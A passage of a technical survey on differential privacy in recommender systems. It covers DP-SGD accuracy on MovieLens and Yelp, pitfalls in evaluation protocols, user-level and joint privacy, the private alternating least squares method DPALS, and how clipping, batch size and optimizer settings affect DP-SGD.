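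The experiments used film ratings from MovieLens-1M and Yelp reviews of Arizona businesses, excluding ratings below three and any user or item with fewer than five ratings.

| | MovieLens-1M | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 6,038 | 9,872 |
| Items | 3,258 | 7,156 |
| Interactions | 835,614 | 175,767 |
| Share of user–item pairs with an interaction | 4.22% | 0.24% |
| Interactions per item, on average | 256 | 25 |

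The last row matters most for DP-SGD. Several of these models used vectors of eight numbers. For vectors of that size at ε = 1, the rule of thumb gives a break-even point of about 10 mentions if each contributes the full clipping norm, and about 100 if each contributes a tenth of it. The average film has more than 100 mentions, and the average business has between 10 and 100.

Parsarad and Wagner measured NDCG@10 at a range of noise levels and calculated ε afterwards. Because training was slow, they repeated each configuration only two to six times, so small differences between curves mean little. Ranking quality fell with ε in almost all cases, but by very different amounts:

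- NCF lost less than 10% at ε ≈ 1. On MovieLens it scored about 0.6 even at ε ≈ 0.1, and on Yelp it exceeded 0.4 at ε ≈ 1.
- BPR scored around 0.4 on both datasets for ε between 1 and 10. BPR and SVD both lost more than NCF as the budget tightened.
- The VAE was the most sensitive to noise. On Yelp it scored poorly even without privacy.

Parsarad and Wagner suggest that deep models tolerate noise because of their high capacity, but this explanation is doubtful because their NCF model has hidden layers of only 16, 8 and 4 units. Training length may have contributed to the gap. Without DP-SGD, BPR and SVD stopped after an average of 21 to 48 epochs because validation results no longer improved. With DP-SGD, both ran to the limit of 400 epochs, which suggests that they were still improving and that a longer run would have scored better, though with weaker privacy.

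The VAE's result may also come from clipping each user's history as a whole. Parsarad and Wagner describe their guarantee as covering single interactions, but a VAE normally treats a user's entire history as one training example. If theirs does, clipping gives the stronger, user-level guarantee, and each film in an average MovieLens history gets only about a tenth of the clipping norm.

*Privacy Preserving Recommender Systems Balancing Personalization with Privacy* (2026) reports the opposite order, with NCF degrading much faster than matrix factorization under the same DP-SGD settings. This is weak evidence because it is an informal observation from one project with synthetic customers, but it counts against treating NCF's robustness as a general property.

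### The comparison with local privacy

Parsarad and Wagner also tested local differential privacy, which randomizes each user's data before training. Its scores changed less with ε than DP-SGD's did, and it outperformed DP-SGD for SVD on both datasets, for BPR on Yelp and for the VAE on MovieLens. This is surprising because local methods usually need much more noise than central ones such as DP-SGD.

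The details of the mechanism may explain this. An item the user liked stays in the data with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or 73% at ε = 1. Under the formulas, each other item is also added with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), or 27%. For a MovieLens user with 138 films, this would keep about 101 real ones and add about 840 false ones, which ought to ruin the rankings. However, the paper also states that only positive feedback is perturbed. If so, no false items enter the data, and anyone who sees an item in a user's randomized history knows that the user chose it, which local differential privacy does not allow. The good results would then have been achieved with much weaker protection. Parsarad and Wagner warn that the same ε may not mean the same protection under the two methods.

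### Which items and users lose

Parsarad and Wagner call the top 20% of items popular and the rest unpopular. As they relaxed privacy, NDCG rose for popular items but barely changed for unpopular ones, where it was low at every ε. Privacy appears to reduce accuracy on unpopular items only slightly, but only because that accuracy is already low. This fits the signal-to-noise estimate for rare items.

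Parsarad and Wagner also sorted users by taste. Popular items make up less than half of a niche user's history and more than 85% of a blockbuster user's, and the remaining users are "diverse". Niche users scored lowest with every model on both datasets, and their scores stopped improving early as ε grew. With NCF and DP-SGD, niche users reached about 0.4 on MovieLens and 0.3 on Yelp, while diverse users reached about 0.7. Blockbuster users scored highest with BPR and SVD. Niche tastes are hard to predict even without privacy, so low scores don't necessarily mean that privacy caused a large loss. But they report that the drops for SVD and BPR were especially large for niche users.

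The accuracy loss also depends on how active a user is. *Fairness-aware Differentially Private Collaborative Filtering* (2023) compares training without privacy to training at ε = 10 and ε = 1, and finds that ranking quality falls at each step. Inactive users, whom private training serves badly, make up 80% of the users in that study. A version of DP-SGD that served them better also raised the overall score.

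Some fairness measures nevertheless improve as ε gets smaller. One is popularity lift, which compares the average popularity of a user's recommendations with that of the user's history. If popular films have an average popularity of 0.30 and unpopular ones 0.03, a history with 70% popular films averages 0.219. A list drawn at random from a catalogue with 20% popular films averages 0.084, so the lift is (0.084 − 0.219)/0.219, or −62%. By this measure, random recommendations reverse the bias towards popular items.

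DP-SGD also shifts rankings toward unpopular items. At low ε, the noise hides the difference between rows for popular and unpopular items, so unpopular items appear more often in the lists. Popularity lift turns negative, and so does a related measure of exposure for item providers. But the NDCG of unpopular items does not rise with their exposure, which means the model shows them to people who don't want them. Parsarad and Wagner therefore describe the apparent gain in fairness as an indirect result of degraded accuracy. The extra exposure might still benefit producers who are paid per view, but it would hardly benefit users.

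### Why scores from different papers cannot be compared

On MovieLens-1M, NCF scored about 0.6, while the private transformer that Ding and colleagues trained stayed below 0.09 even at ε = 10. Differences between the models may account for almost none of this gap.

Ding and colleagues hid only the last film in each user's history and ranked it against the whole catalogue. Parsarad and Wagner hid about a tenth of each user's ratings, which for MovieLens is 14 films on average. They do not state clearly whether they ranked every film or only the hidden ones mixed with a random sample, a common shortcut. Both choices have large effects, as the expected scores of a ranker that guesses at random show:

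| What the random ranker has to find | Expected NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 1 hidden film among 3,258 | 0.001 |
| 14 hidden films among 3,258 | 0.004 |
| 1 hidden film mixed with 100 others | 0.045 |
| 14 hidden films mixed with 100 others | 0.12 |

Trained models show the same pattern. In *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022), Petrov and Macdonald scored non-private models on MovieLens-1M both ways. For the sampled scores, they drew candidates in proportion to popularity.

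| Model | NDCG@10, sampled candidates | NDCG@10, all films |
|---|---|---|
| BPR matrix factorization | 0.274 | 0.038 |
| BERT4Rec, version from the RecBole library | 0.259 | 0.055 |
| SASRec, a transformer | 0.403 | 0.108 |
| BERT4Rec, the authors' best version | 0.475 | 0.152 |

Sampling makes the scores three to seven times higher. The best model without privacy reaches 0.152 when ranking all films, so a score of 0.6 almost certainly reflects an easier test. Sampled candidates and the larger number of hidden films are the most likely explanation, but the paper's description doesn't confirm this.

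Sampling can also change which model scores higher. Matrix factorization beats the RecBole version of BERT4Rec on sampled candidates but loses to it on the full catalogue. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) recounts Krichene and Rendle's proof that such reversals can occur even in expectation. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho, 2021) found that sampling by popularity doesn't fix the problem.

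Sampling can also hide the kind of damage that DP-SGD does to private models. Suppose noise pushes 50 unsuitable films above the one a user would have chosen. On the full catalogue of 3,258, the right film comes 51st and scores 0. A sample of 100 random candidates will include only one or two of those 50 films, so the right film typically comes second or third and scores between 0.5 and 0.63. An experimenter would measure a moderate loss, even though the user's ten-item list would contain only unsuitable films.

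Comparing each private model with a non-private model on the same test is safer. Ding and colleagues give no non-private score, but Petrov and Macdonald tested SASRec, which has a similar design, and also ranked all films. Against SASRec's 0.108, the private transformer is about 22% worse at ε = 10 and 45% worse at ε = 5. Against the best BERT4Rec, it is 44% and 61% worse. These figures are rough because the two papers trained different models in different ways, and the private transformer has the stronger, user-level guarantee. The choice of baseline also matters a great deal, because an undertrained baseline makes the accuracy loss from privacy look smaller. Petrov and Macdonald found that the original BERT4Rec code needed up to 30 times its default training time to match its published results, and that other papers had reported scores for it 10% to 53% below those of a fully trained version.

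### Do private models beat a popularity list?

A plain list of the most popular items is a demanding baseline here because making it private barely reduces its accuracy. Each interaction adds one to a single item's count, so adding random noise of typical size 1/ε to every count is enough to protect it. At ε = 1 the counts change by about one, and at ε = 0.1 by about ten. The average film in MovieLens has 256 ratings and the most popular have far more, so the top of the list would barely change. A private recommender that scores no better than this list has learned nothing useful about individual users.

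Neither Parsarad and Wagner nor Ding and colleagues measure the accuracy of recommending the most popular items to everyone. This baseline matters most for NCF, because its nearly flat accuracy curve is what a popularity ranking would produce. Other results also suggest that NCF behaved like one. With DP-SGD, it recommended a much smaller part of the catalogue than without it. On Yelp, the mix of business types it recommended was far from the mix in users' histories, especially for niche users. Parsarad and Wagner think this is because NCF gets its high NDCG by heavily favouring popular items. If the test used randomly sampled candidates, most of them were unpopular, which would further inflate the accuracy of favouring popular items.

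NCF scored highest for diverse users, whereas a pure popularity list should serve blockbuster users best. If these results by user type are reliable, NCF learned something beyond popularity. We don't know how much of its 0.6 score comes from personal taste.

### What a large ε buys against real attacks

If the accuracy loss is modest only at a large ε, it matters whether such a budget protects anyone in practice. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found that DP-SGD can be useful even when its formal guarantee is meaningless.

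"Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading" compares DP-SGD with five defences that have no formal guarantee, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. It mainly criticises earlier tests for averaging over all records. A scheme that publishes whether one particular person is in the data, but protects everyone else perfectly, would pass such a test if the dataset were large enough. The average is misleading for ordinary models too. An attack on an undefended classifier identified 4% of training images overall, but identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of images that weren't in the training data.

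Aerni and colleagues therefore planted 500 records designed to be as easy to detect as the most vulnerable real ones, such as images with wrong labels, and attacked only those. For three of the five defences, the attack detected roughly 30% to 70% of the planted records at the same false-positive rate. They then tuned DP-SGD for accuracy without limiting ε. With ε above 3,000, DP-SGD leaked about a tenth as much as the best of the other defences, at slightly higher accuracy. A more accurate version had ε above 10⁸, and defences of similar accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times as much as it did. DP-SGD's protection failed when they raised its accuracy to about 92%.

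The formal bound is loose partly because it covers an attacker who sees every noisy update, while a real one usually sees only the finished model. In the ad settings from earlier in this section, an example takes part in about 150 steps at ε = 50. If it pushed the model in the same direction by the full clipping norm C each time, its total push would be 150C, against accumulated noise of about 125C in that direction. An attacker who knew the direction and saw only the final model would identify about 3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the formal bound allows 100%. This calculation assumes that the pushes add up, which they need not do in a neural network, so it offers no guarantee against a cleverer attack.

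The experiments on images do not show how much protection a given ε provides in a recommender. The people most exposed there are probably those with unusual histories, such as the only buyer of several items. A test like the one by Aerni and colleagues would plant such users in the training data and measure how often an attacker finds them. A low average success rate over all users would be weak evidence that these users are safe. They also get some of the worst recommendations.

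## Protecting whole users while keeping their recommendations personal

In its basic form, DP-SGD protects one training example, but a recommender usually has many examples from each person. Protecting all of a person's examples together takes more noise. It also rules out publishing a useful vector for each user, because each vector comes from one person's data. The usual solution is to publish only what the model has learned about items, and to let each user's own recommendations depend freely on that user's history.

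### One interaction or a whole person

User-level privacy covers everything that one person contributed. Example-level privacy covers only one record, such as a rating or an ad impression, so it is weak when a person's records resemble each other. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of customers who chat with a banking assistant. Example-level privacy hides each conversation, but the model may still memorize an account number that a customer mentions in several of them. In a recommender, a person's tastes repeat across records. If someone has bought 20 books about the same illness, hiding any one purchase protects very little, because the other 19 still reveal the illness. Chien and colleagues insist on user-level privacy because a person's correlated ratings can identify them.

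If training is ε-private for one record, a standard result called group privacy guarantees that it is at worst kε-private for k records, with a larger δ. This bound is of little use for recommenders. The average MovieLens-1M user has 138 ratings, so example-level training at ε = 1 guarantees that user only ε = 138, which is effectively no protection.

The actual leak can be far smaller than this bound. In DP-SGD it depends on whether a person's records push the model in the same direction. Suppose an attacker sees only the finished model, knows how a person's records would push it, and accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If training was long, each record pushes with the full clipping norm, and the example-level budget is ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise calculation from earlier sections gives:

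| One person's records | Share of such people the attacker identifies |
|---|---|
| 1 record | 0.2% |
| 20 records pushing in unrelated directions | 2% |
| 20 records pushing in the same direction | 95% |

User-level privacy at ε = 1 would hold the figure below 0.3% in all three cases.

### Capping each person's contribution

The simplest way to protect whole users is to keep at most k examples from each and train with an example-level privacy budget of ε/k. By group privacy, each user then has a budget of ε. The example-level δ must also be smaller than the user-level δ, by a factor of about 16 when k = 10 and ε = 1. Raising k keeps more data but requires more noise.

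Chua, Cui and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features*, using the Criteo Attribution dataset of 16 million ad impressions from 30 days of traffic. The model predicts whether an impression leads to a conversion. They focus on a hybrid method that protects only some of the features, but they also ran ordinary DP-SGD, which protects all of them. The table shows how much ordinary DP-SGD increased AUC loss relative to a non-private model with an AUC of 0.841.

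| User-level ε | 1 example per user | 2 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4% | 13.9% | 19.3% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 10.1% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 8.0% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 9.9% |

At ε = 1, the AUC was about 0.821 with a cap of one example per user and 0.807 with a cap of ten. The cap of one also gave the highest AUC at every other privacy budget tested.

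This is because DP-SGD's noise contributes an error proportional to 1/(N·ε), where N is the number of examples and ε is the example-level budget. A cap of k examples per user divides that budget by k, so the error becomes proportional to k/N. If every user had at least k examples, raising the cap from one to k would also multiply N by k, and the error would stay the same. When some users have fewer, N grows more slowly than k, so the error increases. A higher cap can then improve accuracy only if the variety of the extra examples helps more than the added noise hurts.

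Two details of the experiment somewhat disadvantage the higher caps. Chua and colleagues drew each user's examples with replacement, so a user's ten examples could include the same impression several times. They also used the same number of training steps for every cap, so the model trained on one example per user made more passes over its smaller dataset.

In the same paper, DP-SGD increased AUC loss by 15.1% with example-level privacy at ε = 1, more than the 12.4% increase under the stronger user-level guarantee. This is surprising because a model trained with one example per user satisfies both guarantees, so the weaker one cannot be harder to meet. The number of training steps probably explains the result. Chua and colleagues trained the example-level models for only one or three passes, and longer training might have reversed the order.

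With a cap of one example per user, an ad model can still learn from a single impression that a campaign does well on a site, because the impression includes both as features. But that cap would ruin most rankers. Matrix factorization, for example, learns that two films go together from people who rated both, and it can't do that with only one rating per person. Most rankers therefore need a higher cap, or a way to protect users that adds less noise than group privacy.

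### Clipping a user instead of a record

Group privacy assumes the worst case, in which all k gradients of a user point the same way. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a variant of DP-SGD that avoids this assumption. Each step samples users instead of examples, computes one gradient per user, clips it to length C and adds noise to the sum. One user can then move the sum by at most C, no matter how many records they have. If a user's k gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their sum is only √k times as long as one of them, so C needs to grow by a factor of √k rather than k.

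The method does not need a cap on examples per user, but heavy users can still make a step slow to compute. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), which uses private data to decide how to weight public datasets, combines sampling with clipping in its experiment on Enron emails. Each step averages the loss over a limited number of emails from each sampled user and then clips that user's gradient.

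User-level privacy still lowers accuracy much more than example-level privacy at the same ε, because N in the noise formula becomes the number of users. For MovieLens-1M, this makes N 138 times smaller. If every user had 138 ratings, hiding a whole user would take between √138 ≈ 12 and 138 times as much noise, relative to the signal, as hiding one rating. The lower figure applies when a user's gradients are unrelated, and the higher one when they all point in the same direction. Harder clipping would reduce the noise but increase bias.

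Some models can get user-level privacy from ordinary DP-SGD. Ding and colleagues train their transformer on one sequence per user, containing the user's entire history, so protecting each example protects a whole user. Federated learning, in which phones compute updates from local data and send only the updates to a server, gives nearly the same result. Each phone clips its update before sending it, so the guarantee covers everything on that device. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, companies already train phone keyboard language models this way.

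### Records that belong to two people

User-level methods usually assume that every record belongs to one person. This is true of film ratings, but not of messages or the records used to suggest friends or match buyers with private sellers. *It's My Data Too* (2025) points out that clipping one gradient per user does not give user-level privacy for such shared records, because removing a person also changes the gradients of everyone who shares a record with them.

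Capping the number of records per person also becomes difficult. Suppose the cap is one, and the data contains messages between Ann and Ben, Ben and Cat, and Cat and Dan, in that order. An algorithm that goes down the list keeps Ann–Ben, skips Ben–Cat because Ben has reached his cap, and keeps Cat–Dan. Without Ann, it would keep Ben–Cat and skip Cat–Dan. Ann's presence therefore determines whether the model trains on the record between Cat and Dan, who have never written to her. In a longer chain, one person could change which records are selected for thousands of others, and noise scaled to one record per person would not hide that.

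"It's My Data Too" avoids the problem with a weaker guarantee, called fixed-graph privacy, which protects the content of a person's records but not the fact of who interacted with whom. But in a system that suggests contacts, the list of who interacted with whom may be the most sensitive part. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (Bobocea and Smith, 2026) describes an attacker who has such a model score pairs of people and infers a person's contacts from the highest scores. Fixed-graph privacy does not prevent this attack, even if the messages contain nothing private. For large datasets, *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) distributes the selection of records over many machines and tries to keep as many records as the cap allows.

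Bobocea and Smith protect the contacts as well. Their algorithm repeats the selection for each coordinate of the gradient, starting with the largest values. If the three records in the example have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the kept records add up to 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 with Ann and 0.8 without her. Her presence still changes which records are kept, but the total changes by only 0.8. Bobocea and Smith prove that a cap of D limits the change to D times the largest allowed value. The algorithm selects positive and negative values separately. To keep single values small, it first spreads each gradient over more coordinates.

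They tested the method on two text datasets at a privacy level equivalent to about ε = 4.4 with δ = 10⁻⁵. One has 160,000 votes, with comments, on candidates for Wikipedia administrator, and the other has 50,000 Reddit comments.

| | Wikipedia votes | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Median records per person | 4 | 1 |
| Mean records per person | 29 | 1.8 |
| Most records for one person | 1,260 | 176 |
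| Best cap | 4 to 26, depending on the measure | 1 to 2 |

The best caps were far below the maximum. A non-private model trained on capped data generally improved as the cap rose, so the private models got worse at high caps because of noise, not the selection. Accuracy was about the same as under fixed-graph privacy, although Bobocea and Smith chose caps and other settings without counting the privacy loss from that choice.

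The method is much too slow for a large recommender. Training a Reddit model with 27,017 parameters took about five hours, compared with nine minutes under fixed-graph privacy. Spreading out the gradients took roughly 60% of the time. The selection took most of the rest because it runs for every coordinate at every step. The method also has to process the full dataset at each step, since the proof doesn't cover random batches.

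### Why nobody can publish a private user vector

Matrix factorization stores a vector for each user. No cap or clipping rule can make these vectors both private and useful, because the only information about a user's taste comes from that user's own data. The signal-to-noise estimate for embedding rows gives a ratio of about 0.03 at ε = 1 for a row of 64 numbers with a single contributor, which means the row is almost pure noise.

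The obstacle is in the definition of privacy, so a better algorithm would not remove it. Suppose a system would recommend an obscure film with a probability of 0.1% to someone about whom it knows nothing. If the recommendation itself has to satisfy user-level privacy with ε = 1, the system can show the film to its greatest fan with a probability of at most 0.27%, plus δ. Privacy limits how much the output can change with the user's data, but personalization requires it to change a great deal. At ε = 8 the bound is loose enough to allow personalization, but it also allows an observer to learn a great deal about the user.

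### Joint differential privacy

The conflict disappears if users may see results based on their own data. Joint differential privacy makes this exception precise. Let A be an algorithm that takes the data of n users and gives each of them an output, such as a list of films. Let A₋ᵢ(D) be all of these outputs except the one for user i. A is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every user i, every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in whether they contain user i's data, and every set S of possible outputs for the other users,

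Pr[A₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

This definition differs from ordinary user-level privacy only in the subscript −i, which excludes user i's own recommendations from the guarantee. If Ann rates 50 horror films, her own recommendations may fill up with horror immediately. All other users' recommendations must look almost the same as if she had never joined, even if those users pool their lists to find out what she watches.

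A recommender can meet this definition in two stages.

1. Train the item vectors with user-level differential privacy and publish them.
2. Let each user compute their own vector from the published item vectors and their own history, without any noise.

Ben's recommendations depend on the published item vectors and on Ben's history. Of these, Ann's data can affect only the item vectors, which are already private with respect to her. Calculations on a private result don't weaken its guarantee, and adding Ben's own history reveals nothing about Ann. The same holds for the recommendations of all users except Ann taken together, so the whole system has the same ε and δ as the item vectors.

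Models that take a user's history as input fit this scheme unchanged. The transformer that Ding and colleagues trained has no user table. Its item vectors and network weights satisfy user-level privacy, and a user gets personal recommendations by feeding their own history into the published model. A user who joins after training can do the same, whereas with matrix factorization they would first have to solve a small equation.

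### Private alternating least squares

The private matrix factorization method of Chien and colleagues, called DPALS, builds on alternating least squares. If the item vectors are fixed, finding the best vector for a user is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the same is true for items when the user vectors are fixed. The non-private algorithm simply alternates between the two. DPALS starts from random item vectors and adds three protections to each round:

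1. Solve for every user i. If vⱼ is the vector of item j, rᵢⱼ the user's rating of it, I the identity matrix and λ a constant that keeps vectors small, the solution is uᵢ = (λI + Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ)⁻¹ · Σⱼ rᵢⱼvⱼ. The sums run over the items the user has rated.
2. Clip each uᵢ to a maximum length, which was 1 in the experiments.
3. Keep at most k of each user's ratings for the item step.
4. For every item j, compute the matrix Hⱼ = λI + Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ and the vector wⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼuᵢ over the users whose rating of the item survived the cap. Add independent Gaussian noise to both.
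5. Solve for every item: vⱼ = Hⱼ⁻¹wⱼ. Before this, replace any negative eigenvalues of Hⱼ with zero, and use a pseudoinverse if Hⱼ then has no inverse.

Only the item vectors from step 5 become public. User vectors stay secret, so step 1 needs no noise. In practice, Chien and colleagues select each user's k ratings once, before training, and favour ratings of rarer films.

Suppose each vector is a single number and λ is zero. Every rater of a film has u = 0.5 and rates it one star above average, and the noise added to H and w has a standard deviation of 20. Without noise, v is 2, because 0.5 × 2 gives the correct rating of 1. If 10,000 people rated the film, H is 2,500 and w is 5,000, so the noise changes v by only about 1%. If 40 people rated it, H is 10 and w is 20, so the noise's standard deviation is twice H and equal to w. H then comes out negative about 31% of the time, though a sum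 of squares can't be negative. Chien and colleagues found that accuracy was terrible without the correction for negative eigenvalues.

The required noise follows from how much one user can change the sums. Clipping limits the user's effect on each item, the cap limits the number of items to k, and there are T rounds. Since every item has separate sums, the total effect has a length proportional to √(k·T) and not to k·T. Chien and colleagues set the noise multiplier to

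σ = √(2kT · (ε + ln(1/δ))) / ε.

This formula appears to count only one noisy release per item in each round, but DPALS makes two (Hⱼ and wⱼ). Accounting for both requires √2 times as much noise. The noise levels that Chien and colleagues report for their experiments account for both, so the ε values below should be correct. With k = 50, T = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the corrected σ is about 71 at ε = 1 and 9 at ε = 10.

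### Where DPALS saves budget

The best private DPALS models in the experiments used one to three rounds, while the non-private version used 15. Because σ grows with √T, 15 rounds would need 2.7 times as much noise as two rounds. The extra noise would directly affect the final item vectors, because each round recomputes them from scratch.

DP-SGD also needs more noise per step when it takes more steps, but its small updates average out much of that noise, so counting steps isn't enough to compare it with DPALS. Many of DP-SGD's steps use privacy budget to measure gradients at a point that training soon leaves behind, whereas a least-squares solve directly computes the best item vectors for the current user vectors. DPALS also uses the curvature of the problem, given by Hⱼ, so it doesn't have to approach the solution in small steps.

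Solving for each item separately keeps noise from spreading between items within a round, but the noise can still spread in the next round, which computes user vectors from all the item vectors. Chien and colleagues observed that noisy vectors for rare films then damaged the vectors of users and other films.

Chien and colleagues argue for these advantages over DP-SGD but don't test them. Their experiments compare DPALS with a private version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, the best earlier method, which builds up the matrix of predicted ratings in many small additions. On synthetic data with 20,000 users, DPALS had a lower error after two rounds than private Frank–Wolfe had after 40, at the same noise level. They suggest using DP-SGD inside the item step as an alternative, but leave that comparison to future work.

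In theory, DPALS also benefits more from additional users. Halving its error bound takes about twice as many users, compared with 32 times as many for private Frank–Wolfe. The proof for DPALS assumes that ratings are missing purely at random. Real users choose what they watch, so the proof is more useful for explaining how error falls as users are added than for predicting the error on a real dataset.

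### Results on MovieLens

The two main tests used larger MovieLens datasets than those in the previous section. MovieLens 10M has about 70,000 users and 10,677 films. The task is to predict ratings between 0.5 and 5 stars, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a mistake in stars. MovieLens 20M, in the version used here, has about 137,000 users and 20,108 films. The task is to recommend 20 films from the full catalogue. Recall@20 here divides by 20 instead of by the number of hidden films for users with more than 20 hidden films.

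| ε | MovieLens 10M: RMSE (lower is better) | MovieLens 20M: Recall@20 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.940 | 0.312 |
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.853 | 0.337 |
| 20 | 0.837 | 0.344 |
| No privacy, alternating least squares | 0.785 | 0.360 |

Compared with non-private training, user-level privacy at ε = 1 raises the rating error by 20% and lowers recall by 13%. At ε = 10, the error rises by 9% and recall falls by 6%. The private figures are averages over 20 runs, which varied by less than 0.5%, and they don't account for the privacy loss from tuning. The non-private recall comes from an earlier publication.

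The recall result is remarkable for such a strong guarantee, but comparing it with matrix factorization makes the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. Without privacy, a company could use a better model. An autoencoder had already reached a Recall@20 of 0.414 on the same test, and DPALS at ε = 1 is 25% below that.

Much of the loss in rating accuracy comes from the cap on ratings per user. When Chien and colleagues trained the non-private model on at most 50 ratings per user, its RMSE rose from 0.785 to 0.812, even with no noise added. That increase is about 40% of the gap between the non-private model and DPALS at ε = 10. Raising the cap k would recover some of that accuracy, but the noise scale σ would have to grow with √k.

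Chien and colleagues compared DPALS with private Frank–Wolfe on the 400 most popular films in MovieLens 10M, because private Frank–Wolfe did not scale to the full catalogue without changes. DPALS had an RMSE of 0.886 at ε = 0.8 and 0.815 at ε = 16. Its error was 7% to 11.6% lower than that of private Frank–Wolfe, and the advantage grew with ε. Even when trained on 16,000 of the 69,692 users (23%), DPALS did better than private Frank–Wolfe trained on all of them. Popular films are the easiest case for private training, and both methods did worse on the full catalogue, which has far fewer users per film.

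The MovieLens 20M test also shows that private item vectors work for new users. The roughly 10,000 people in the test set contributed nothing to training. For each of them, the system computed a vector from one part of their history and predicted the other part. This step involved no noise or clipping, and it used none of the privacy budget because nobody else's results depended on it.

### What joint privacy leaves exposed

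Joint differential privacy does not protect a user from someone who sees that user's recommendations. A partner who shares the television might see a row of films about divorce and infer what the other person has been watching. Strangers could make similar inferences if a service shows a user's suggested playlist on a public profile. The attack by Chi and colleagues from the first section compares a target's recommendations with the target's history. The definition leaves out the target's own recommendations, so training the item vectors at ε = 1 does not limit the attack's success.

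User vectors need the same protection as viewing histories because they are computed from those histories without noise. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover passing them to advertisers or using them to show people what "similar users" are watching. A company could add noise before sharing them, but a user vector with enough noise to be private contains almost no information about the user.

The guarantee also assumes that users trust the company running the system, which sees the raw ratings and the sums before it adds noise. DPALS could reduce the need for this trust because a phone could do the user's part of each round, which uses only public item vectors and the user's own ratings. Cryptographic secure aggregation would let a server learn the totals for each item without seeing any one person's contribution. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that such protocols use a lot of resources, and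 that the privacy guarantee can weaken unnoticed if phones drop out before sending their share of the noise. They see more promise in secure hardware that decrypts data only for a program whose code outsiders can inspect.

The privacy guarantee applies to each account rather than each person, so someone with two accounts in a system with ε = 1 has an effective budget of about ε = 2. If five relatives with separate accounts all look for books about one family member's illness, the budget for that fact can reach ε = 5. Retraining also weakens the guarantee, because each new set of item vectors computed from the same ratings reveals a little more. Twelve independent monthly releases at ε = 1 each could add up to ε = 12 by the simplest accounting rule, although tighter accounting would give a lower total.

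## Tuning batch size, clipping, optimizer and accounting

The settings of DP-SGD can matter more than the privacy budget. At ε = 0.5, the Criteo click model reached an AUC of 0.774 with one combination of settings, but another combination gave 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Denison and colleagues varied most of the settings and found that the best value of one often depends on the others.

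### Optimizer and learning rate

Without privacy, the click model used Yogi, a relative of Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 1,024. The same optimizer and learning rate worked badly under DP-SGD. Denison and colleagues tried five optimizers (SGD, Yogi, Adagrad, Adam and AdamW) at learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They chose SGD at 0.01, which raised the AUC considerably.

Yogi probably fails because rarely used embedding rows drift far even if the noise is small, as explained earlier for Adam.

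A learning rate of 0.1 worked better than 0.01 at large ε but worse at small ε, because larger steps amplify the noise along with the signal. The later experiments kept the rate at 0.01, which makes their results for the clipping norm harder to interpret.

### Clipping norm

A larger clipping norm C reduces bias but adds noise. These are the AUCs for batches of 1,024 and eight passes over the data:

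| ε | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.752 | 0.761 | 0.697 |
| 8 | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.747 |

With C = 1, the AUC hardly changes between ε = 0.5 and ε = 8, so something other than noise limits the model. With C = 30, noise is clearly the problem, and training fails completely at ε = 0.5. By a rough calculation, noise alone would move every parameter by about 0.6 over that run, given the published recipe's momentum and decaying learning rate. Weights in a layer as wide as this model's typically start at around 0.04, so the noise overwhelms the ordinary layers as well as the embedding tables.

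The gain from raising C from 1 to 3 at larger ε may come partly from larger updates, not only from lower bias. If C is so small that it shortens nearly every gradient, tripling it makes every update three times as long, as tripling the learning rate would. Since the learning rate was fixed, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, got their best results with a clipping norm C small enough to clip almost every gradient throughout training. This amounts to gradient normalization, which scales every example's gradient to the same length. They trained with Adam, which cancels out the overall scale of the gradients, so a small C did not slow training as it would with SGD.

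Normalization is riskier for click models because clicks are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 similar ads get a click and the model correctly predicts 5% for each. With the usual loss, each click pushes the prediction up with a force of 0.95, and each non-click pushes it down with 0.05. Both totals are 4.75, so the prediction stays at 5%. If normalization makes all the pushes equally strong, the 95 pushes down outweigh the 5 pushes up, and the prediction falls far below the true rate. AUC could fail to reflect much of this damage because it doesn't measure calibration.

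### Batch size and passes over the data

The setting that had failed, C = 30 at ε = 0.5, worked with larger batches. Its AUC rose from 0.5 to 0.769 with batches of 8,192 and 32 passes, and to 0.774 with batches of 16,384 and 64 passes. Anyone who had first tuned C at a batch size of 1,024 would have chosen C = 1 and never tried the better combination.

Batch size cancels out of the earlier signal-to-noise rule only when σ is well above 1. With batches of 1,024, an example takes part in only about eight of 250,000 steps. The noise in a single step must hide the example almost on its own, because the example would be exposed if it were detectable in even one step. At ε = 0.5, σ therefore can't fall much below 0.64, however rarely the example takes part.

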